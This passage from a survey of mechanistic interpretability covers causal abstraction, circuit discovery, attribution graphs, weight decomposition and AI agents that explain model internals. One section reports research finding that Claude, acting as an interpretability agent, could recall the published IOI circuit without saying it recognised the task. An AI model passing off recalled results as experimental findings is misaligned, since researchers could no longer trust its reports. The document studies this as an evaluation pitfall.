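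That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which returns the output to 5 for the third neuron. The false direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Wu and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, although the footnote in their reply is wrong, because they expected rescaling to make the third neuron look even worse.

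A better test is whether the output depends on a value that ordinary inputs never produce. Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural because the first and third neurons normally agree, but the mismatch is harmless because the output ignores the first neuron. The false direction sets the second neuron, which is always 0 on ordinary inputs, to 2, which changes the output.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The directions in its MLP layers had an IIA of only 0.0% to 4.2%, on a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the swap reduced the logit difference between the two names, which can shrink a lot without changing the answer. These directions would have failed a test that required a high IIA, but the toy network shows that a false direction can pass that test too. Geiger, who co-wrote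 the reply, later co-authored the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, so the disagreement may have been partly about terminology.

### Is a linear map the right restriction?

Restricting the map to rotations blocks the construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because a rotation can't assign a separate activation to each mixed code. The restriction doesn't solve the other two problems, because the false direction in the toy network is linear and the 159 mappings for XOR used plain groups of neurons.

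A theorem from October 2026 gives another reason to doubt that linearity is the right dividing line. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with an abstraction that already holds, in which each concept corresponds to a block of several coordinates. They ask which reversible changes of the coordinates preserve it. This matters because some methods guarantee block identifiability, which means they recover each block as a whole but leave the coordinates inside it undetermined, so two training runs can produce different coordinates for the same block.

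They proved that any reversible change within a block is safe, however non-linear it is. Reordering the coordinates is also safe if the researcher keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Every other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction that someone could build on those blocks.

Suppose two concepts are stored as separate bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂. If we replace *x*₁ with *y*₁, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 otherwise, and keep *y*₂ = *x*₂, no information is lost, but reading the first concept now takes both bits. Setting *x*₁ to 0 means copying *y*₂ into *y*₁, so the value *y*₁ needs depends on *y*₂. A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, if the concept is only whether two bits differ, flipping both of them whenever a third bit is 1 doesn't affect it.

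Zaghw and colleagues also tried to transfer edits between small autoencoders trained on artificial data. Of ten autoencoders besides the reference model, they kept the four that reconstructed the data well enough. An edit designed for the reference model had nearly the intended effect in all four, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data. The test was favourable because the autoencoders' design matched the way the data were generated.

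The theorem can help researchers compare alignment maps. Two maps that differ only within blocks give the same explanation in different coordinates, so they shouldn't count as competing explanations. Researchers can't use the theorem to check whether a trained map is correct, because it assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are already known.

### Checking a match against what the map could have learned

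Researchers can also keep flexible maps and report how accuracy changes with complexity. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the comparison across maps is much more informative than the 8-layer map's perfect score. But nobody knows how much extra accuracy should justify an extra layer. Probing researchers debated the same question without settling it, and proposed control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's, plots of accuracy against complexity, and scores that penalise a probe for the information needed to describe it.

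A simpler check is to compare the trained network with an untrained one. If a map matches the algorithm equally well before and after training, its score isn't evidence of what the model learned. The 8-layer map fails this check on IOI. The linear map does better, since its score rises as the model learns the task. The comparison can also give confusing results, as in the two smallest Pythia models, where the non-linear map matched the untrained network better than the trained one. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the input harder to recover.

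A failed comparison doesn't show that the trained model lacks the variable, because a map that can compute the variable from any network will score 100% whether or not the trained model computes it itself.

The difference between the trained and random networks was clearest when the test used new names. In the main IOI experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names in the two sets. The non-linear map no longer found a match in the random network. In the trained network it still scored 100%, and the linear map also did reasonably well. The non-linear map had apparently memorised how the random network represented particular names, which testing on new sentences alone had not revealed.

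This result comes from one task and one size of model, and a better map might pass even this test on a random network. The random activations still contain both names, so a map trained on enough of them might learn a general rule for comparing names. Testing on held-out inputs also can't distinguish between two algorithms that both generalise, and the XOR network has only four inputs, so nothing can be held out except noisy copies of them.

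## Tracing how the weights compute a concept

A successful swap shows that a model uses a concept stored at some place in its activations, but not how the weights put the concept there or what later layers do with it. Attention heads are the easiest place to start because most of what a head does follows from two products of its weight matrices.

### Reading an attention head from its weights

Call the matrices that produce a head's query, key and value vectors *Q*, *K* and *V*, and the matrix that it applies to the averaged values *O*. Let *x*ᵢ be the stream's vector at the current position and *x*ⱼ the vector at an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues showed that the matrices matter only in pairs:

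attention score = (*Qx*ᵢ)·(*Kx*ⱼ) = *x*ᵢᵀ(*Q*ᵀ*K*)*x*ⱼ

what the head adds from position *j* = *A*ᵢⱼ(*OV*)*x*ⱼ

The attention weight *A*ᵢⱼ comes from the scores, so the query-key product *Q*ᵀ*K* determines which earlier positions the head reads from. The output-value product *OV* determines what it writes as a result.

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, every *x* comes directly from the token embeddings, so researchers can expand each product into a table with one row and one column per token. The query-key table shows how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token. The output-value table shows how much attending to a token raises the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

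For example, one head can learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In its query-key table, "in" and "at" both attend to an earlier "keep", and in its output-value table, "keep" raises both "mind" and "bay". Suppose "in" and "at" each attend to "keep" with a weight of 0.5, and the output-value table has a 2 for both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 1 to the scores of both words, whether the current word is "in" or "at". Because the output-value table doesn't depend on the current word, the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This error would be puzzling from the model's output alone, but it follows from the two tables.

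In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied: when they attended to a token, they raised that token's score. Wang and colleagues used a similar output-value calculation on the name movers in the IOI circuit.

In deeper models, earlier heads can change a later head's query, key or value. For example, the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit write information at "went" that the induction heads use in their keys. Each combination adds another matrix product, so the number of paths grows quickly with depth. MLPs are non-linear, so researchers can't reduce them to matrix products. For most models, they have to find the important paths by experiment.

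### Automating the search for a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the counterfactual prompts and the size of the components. Their algorithm, ACDC, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and save the activations.
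2. Start at the output and take the connections into it one at a time.
3. Replace what a connection carries with its counterfactual value, and measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's.
4. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Do the same for each earlier component, working back to the input.

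Suppose τ is 0.01 and the connections removed so far have produced a distance of 0.050. If removing the next connection raises the distance to 0.054, the increase is less than τ, so the connection is removed and the next test starts from 0.054. A connection whose removal would then raise the distance to 0.070 is kept. Small increases can therefore add up, and in one experiment the order of the tests changed the result.

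ACDC did well on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. It kept 68 of 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five component types in that circuit. On IOI, ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low. Results also depended on the measure and the counterfactual. For two tiny models built to run a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched with zeros, but did poorly when it patched with activations from other inputs.

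Each test in ACDC requires another run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimated the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect of a connection ≈ (*e*(counterfactual) − *e*(clean)) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

Here *e* is what the connection carries and *L* is the measured output, such as the logit difference. The derivative is the slope at the clean activation, so the estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant up to the counterfactual, which it often doesn't. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, the method matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

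The slope can also be exactly zero. This happens if *L* measures the distance from the clean output, because that distance is at its minimum before anything changes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids this problem by using the several-point version from the *MIB* comparison, because the slope isn't zero at the other points.

All these methods depend on counterfactual prompts, which take work to design and can change which circuit is found. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with paraphrases. The method computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to each weight, averages over paraphrases of the same prompt, and looks for directions that these gradients share within a layer. On twelve tasks in two small models, it did about as well as the gradient methods or better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known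 circuit. The circuits were still scored using counterfactual activations, so the evaluation still depends on the choice of counterfactual prompts.

None of these methods explains what passes along a connection, and Conmy and colleagues left that step to people.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs use labelled features as their components, so the connections are easier to interpret. The features come from transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

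*a*(layer *l*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*l*) *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(layer *l*) = *D*(1→*l*) *a*(1) + … + *D*(*l*→*l*) *a*(*l*)

Here *x* is the residual stream, *ŷ* is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. About 235 of its features were active per token.

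Replacing all the MLPs in a model gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the share on ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors in one layer affect the layers after it.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP's output back in as an "error node". They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling at their values in the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because they have added whatever was missing. With these parts fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input to later features:

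edge from *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 1.0 and an error node contributes 0.5, the Austin feature's total input is 3.0. Half of that input comes from the Texas feature, and the sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

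Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes often remain. Researchers then group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

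In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming groups both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't go through Texas.

They tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming group mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made the model give answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer.

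Changes in the output are better evidence than changes in other features. When the researchers intervene up to a certain layer, they hold everything before it at chosen values, so features in those layers are guaranteed to change as the graph predicts.

The method also found a plan for "rabbit" in Haiku's version of the carrot couplet, as the NLA later did in Opus 4.6's version. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

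### Where the graphs fail

Many failures involve attention, because the graphs fix the attention weights without explaining them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this prediction, but not that an attention head attended to it because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows that the model picked option B because of a feature marking B as correct. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

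Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the query-key product to explain attention scores in terms of features. If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For example, one pair could be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, call this progress but say it doesn't usually produce simple circuits, because the model can spread one attention pattern over many heads.

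Unusual text causes a different failure. When a user asked for malware in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on those letters were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The replacement model may also compute an answer differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The cross-layer design can also hide steps. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that write to only one layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, so it is simpler but possibly less accurate.

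### From one prompt to the weights

Each attribution graph explains a single prompt. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could give a more general account. The weight for the direct route through the residual stream is the dot product of the direction one feature writes and the direction another reads. Many of these weights have no practical effect because they connect features that are never active together.

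Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only features that were active on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku put the total at roughly 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, these paths gave 95. The weights showed the same pattern across other sums. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

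When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. It looks as if the model added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The experiment is better evidence that the model has a separate path for the last digit than it is for any exact account of how that path works.

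Researchers can also use these weights to label features. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes WeightLens, which does this without using a language model to infer what a collection of excerpts has in common. WeightLens multiplies the direction a feature reads by every token's embedding and keeps the tokens with unusually high scores. It then adds tokens from the labels of earlier features that have unusually strong connections to this one. A candidate token stays in the label only if it activates the feature when the model processes it.

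Across four layers of Gemma 2 2B, the basic WeightLens labels scored 0.47–0.71 for clarity, compared with 0.28–0.54 for labels based on activations. Clarity measures whether text written from the label activates the feature. The WeightLens labels generally did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature responds only to what the label describes. Steering with a feature rarely moved the output towards its label, whichever method produced the label.

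WeightLens suits features that respond to particular words regardless of context. For other features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues trace which earlier tokens contributed through attention and show a language model only those tokens. They also group examples by the components that activated the feature, so that a feature with several causes can get a separate description for each, which the model then combines.

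### Splitting the weights into parts

Transcoders replace the MLPs with different functions, so even a perfect graph would describe those functions rather than the original MLPs. Parameter decomposition instead tries to write the original weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix like this:

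*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + remainder

When a part receives an activation *h*, it adds *u*(*v*·*h*) to the output, so it reads along *v* and writes along *u*. Suppose *v*₁ = (1, 0), *u*₁ = (1, 1), *v*₂ = (0, 1) and *u*₂ = (1, −1). For the activation (3, 0), the first part outputs (3, 3) and the second outputs zero, so removing the second doesn't change the result. For (0, 3), the first part outputs zero, so it can be removed instead.

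A second network learns to predict which parts the model needs for each input. Training encourages it to mark as few parts as possible, and each part to be needed only rarely. The model's output should also stay the same when any combination of the unmarked parts is weakened or removed. This rules out some misleading explanations, such as one that omits two parts because they cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method should count both as needed.

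Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination, so they sample some at random and use an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones. This search is the main difference from their earlier method, which hadn't been applied to a full language model.

They decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed, 9,972 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Keeping only the needed parts made the model noticeably worse:

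| What remains of the model | Loss on new text | Share of training compute at which the original had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The decomposition also fails a harder version of its own test, a longer search for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded parts. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, so some of these parts clearly matter together. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they haven't established how much resistance is enough.

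With the usual training objectives, their method lost less performance than transcoders for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they matched the objectives, although their method held up better when the test differed from the training objective. It can also decompose attention, where many parts spanned several heads. As a proof of concept, they used their findings to hand-edit the weights behind the model's predictions about emotions.

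Several papers try to make this approach more practical. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses much less compute by looking only for parts that process a chosen set of data. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more scalable decomposition based on activations, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses weight decomposition to find circuits.

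### Training models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models that would be easier to analyze. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its average activation. A node here can be a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, which is much smaller than an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

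One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that a researcher might have understood them without knowing the task.

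Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding tokens, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation predicted a failure on new inputs, which is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

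These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match leading models. Some of their circuits are also much less tidy. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Explaining one circuit took about a day of a researcher's time.

To study an ordinary model, the researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models store some information in corresponding ways, but they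 don't show that the ordinary model has the same circuit.

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions that hold across all kinds of training text. They had a language model describe when removing a weight changes the studied model's predictions, then tested the description on new text. In sparse models, which are designed to be easy to interpret, only 12–31% of weights had a single short description that passed, though this was a larger share than in ordinary models.

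## Having AI agents explain the parts of a model

Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to explain one circuit, even in models they had trained to be easy to analyze. Researchers therefore want to hand more of this work to interpretability agents, AI systems that choose and run experiments on another model's internals. Automation has reached most stages of an investigation:

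| Stage | Automated? | By whom or what |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Rarely | People pick the behaviour or concept and supply the prompts |
| Locate the parts | Mostly | Search algorithms such as ACDC and attribution patching |
| Form hypotheses | Yes | A language model |
| Design experiments | Yes | An agent, with tools that people built |
| Interpret the results | Yes | Usually the same agent |
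| Judge the explanation | Partly | A judge model or an automatic score, with people checking a sample |

Locating the parts doesn't require a language model, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, offers thirteen algorithms for it. Most agents that explain circuits start from an existing circuit, so any mistakes in it carry over into their explanations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared automatically discovered circuits of equal size and found that the faithfulness score can be higher for the circuit that behaves worse on new prompts.

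The newer work is in the middle stages. One-shot pipelines for labeling neurons give a language model a fixed set of evidence, whereas an agent decides what evidence to collect next.

### Test functions and image neurons

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested an early interpretability agent on more than 2,000 functions whose rules the researchers knew. Some functions did arithmetic or edited text, and others imitated parts of a language model. One returned a country's capital, unless the country was in South America. The agent couldn't see the rule, so it chose inputs such as Japan or Peru, looked at the outputs, revised its guess, and then wrote a description of the function.

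The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed exceptions like the one for South America. Its score depended heavily on how strict the test was. For functions that edit text, the agent's code reproduced the function exactly in only 23% of cases, but the score was 82% when a judge model used the agent's written description to pick the right input-output pair out of three.

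Letting the agent choose its own inputs didn't always help. For functions that respond to a topic, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it chose every input. It scored 0.89 when it ran no experiments and only described the outputs for ten inputs supplied by the researchers, two of them related to the topic. Agents tended to start with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds only to arachnids. Starting from the researchers' examples and then experimenting worked best. This raised the score for functions that return facts, such as the colour of a gemstone, from 0.74 to 0.92, but left the score for topics at 0.89.

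The same group then moved on to real neurons in image models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. MAIA can retrieve the 15 images that activate a neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones, and write programs that combine these steps.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The images that most activated the neuron showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA considered whether it responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the activation, which supported the necktie hypothesis.

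The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three models. Its descriptions predicted activations on new images better than those of an earlier one-shot labeller, and often about as well as those of human experts using the same tools. But MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first guess or drew conclusions from very few images. To partly remedy this, it could have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments, but people still had to steer MAIA. Researchers continue to use the design. For example, *AnyBottle* (2026) labels visual concepts with a MAIA agent.

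### An agent that explains circuits

MAIA describes what activates a neuron. Explaining a circuit also requires saying what each part contributes to a task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to do this using Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives 20 prompts and one component of a known circuit. It has four tools: the logit lens, activation patching, one that shows where an attention head attends from a given position, and one that lists a prompt's tokens with their positions so that the agent can specify positions for the other three.

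The agent starts with logit-lens readings and attention weights for ten of the prompts. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and proposes experiments to distinguish them. It can write its own prompts, and it stops when it settles on one hypothesis. After the agent has described every component, Claude groups components that seem to have the same function, without running more experiments.

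In one run, the agent studied head 9.9, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit. It noticed that when Gregory was the giver, the head put 0.81 of its attention at the final "to" on "Joseph". The head might have been attending to the recipient of a gift, whichever person wasn't acting, or a name near the start. To find out, the agent tried sentences such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also reversed the order of the names and added a third person.

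The agent concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, which is close to Wang and colleagues' account. But it also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of the name, because patching hadn't transferred specific names. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the agent's own logit-lens readings, in which the head's output made the attended name almost certain, and it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' evidence that name movers copy whatever name they attend to.

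Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with those in published analyses of six circuits:

| Task | What the model has to supply | Model | Components | Experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The recipient's name | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The recipient's name | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
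| Acronyms | The last letter, as in "CEO" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | The colour of an object mentioned earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The first circuit has 18 heads instead of 26 because Haklay and colleagues left out the backup name movers.

A judge model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's explanations and picked the closest of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues counted how often GPT-5 picked the right description, first for single components and then for groups. They also measured how closely the agent's groups matched the experts' groups. Suppose the experts' groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the agent's are {A, B} and {C, D, E}. Under the best pairing of the groups, four of the five components match, so the score is 0.8.

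Over three runs per task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component analysis. It didn't consistently match the experts but came close enough to look competitive. A one-shot system did about as well. It gave Claude the results of all the tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen counterfactuals for the patching, and Claude described each component in a single pass.

The agent's extra freedom therefore didn't consistently improve its agreement with the experts. Haklay and colleagues still consider the freedom an advantage, because the agent tested whether its hypotheses held on unfamiliar prompts, which the one-shot system couldn't do. Their scores compare only the final descriptions, not the quality of the experiments behind them. Checks that rerun the code behind a finding could measure that quality.

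### Why agreement with experts can mislead

The experts' descriptions aren't always right. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of them. The head may still play that role in IOI sentences, but an agent shouldn't lose points for doubting the label.

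They found a similar problem in entity tracking. The published analysis describes 40 attention heads as fetching the right object from prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q". In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. Because each prompt contains several objects, a head that attends most to the right one 30% of the time may still be useful, but "fetches the right object" overstates what it does.

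Agreement can also come from a model recalling published results. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any tools, it listed the name movers and S-inhibition heads by layer and number and gave their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately. It described head 10.7 as lowering the score of the wrong name, but Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of the right one.

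This kind of memorisation is easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and it rarely used the original paper's terms, though the one-shot system did describe head 9.9 as following a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, so imperfect answers don't rule out memorisation either.

Claude said it didn't know of an entity-tracking circuit, but from one example it guessed that early heads link objects to boxes, later heads find the box in the question, and the last heads copy the object to the end. This broadly fits the published account. Any network that solves the task has to do something similar, so a vague description can match the experts' without any experiment.

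### Scrambling the evidence

To test how far Claude relied on its memory of the IOI circuit, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that its tools returned. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

mixed result = (1 − *α*) × original + *α* × shuffled

At *α* = 0 the evidence is intact, and at *α* = 1 it is completely scrambled. If Claude were reciting the paper, its score should stay about the same as *α* increases.

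The scores of both the agent and the one-shot system changed little up to *α* = 0.7, then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

The stable scores at lower values of *α* are harder to interpret. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recovered the real pattern from the noisy data. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over the other 13 tokens. At *α* = 0.7, "Mary" gets about 0.25, while the token that the shuffle assigned her original weight gets about 0.56. If each prompt has its own shuffle, this false peak moves from prompt to prompt, but the token in Mary's role always gets about 0.25. A careful reader of ten prompts could notice this without knowing the paper.

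The test also doesn't show how well Claude would have done on an unfamiliar circuit, because Claude could use the evidence and still rely on memory to interpret it. Measuring that requires circuits that aren't in the training data.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't need experts' explanations. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swapped the query-key weights and measured the change, then did the same for the output-value weights. The distance between the heads is the average of the two effects:

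dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD(query-key swap) + √JSD(output-value swap))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and is zero if they haven't changed. Haklay and colleagues measured the distances on 40 examples per task.

A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

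*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, then *s* is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. Averaged over heads, the scores were as follows, with the best single grouping in brackets:

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | One-shot system |
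|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The agent's average grouping was better than chance on every task but worse than the experts'. Its best groupings beat the experts' on three tasks, but it had an advantage because each was picked from 15 attempts using the same score used to compare them. Both systems did worst on entity tracking, which has by far the largest circuit.

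On IOI in GPT-2 small, groupings with a better silhouette score tended to agree more with the experts (rank correlation of 0.74). The correlation was weaker on three other tasks and almost absent for Pythia-160M, at 0.03. Since the experts can be wrong, a low correlation doesn't prove that the new score is flawed.

The score has clearer weaknesses. It depends only on how the agent groups the heads, so an agent could group them correctly and still be wrong about what they do. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable, whatever their functions. Swapping two heads that do have the same function may fail if their layers encode the relevant information in different directions. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

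### Circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 circuits built from short programs. A compiler turns each program into a transformer whose parts have known functions. The compiled weights look unnatural, so the collection's creators trained new transformers to do the same calculations with the same parts but more realistic weights. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI circuits and wrote descriptions of all 163 components in the rest.

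One of these models computes the fraction of tokens so far that were "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the results.

The agent HyVE first observes a component's activations and proposes a hypothesis about its role. It then plans a test, runs it by changing activations, and decides whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If not, it tries again, with at most three hypotheses per component. Finally, it assigns each component one of five types, such as "aggregator", and describes the circuit's overall task.

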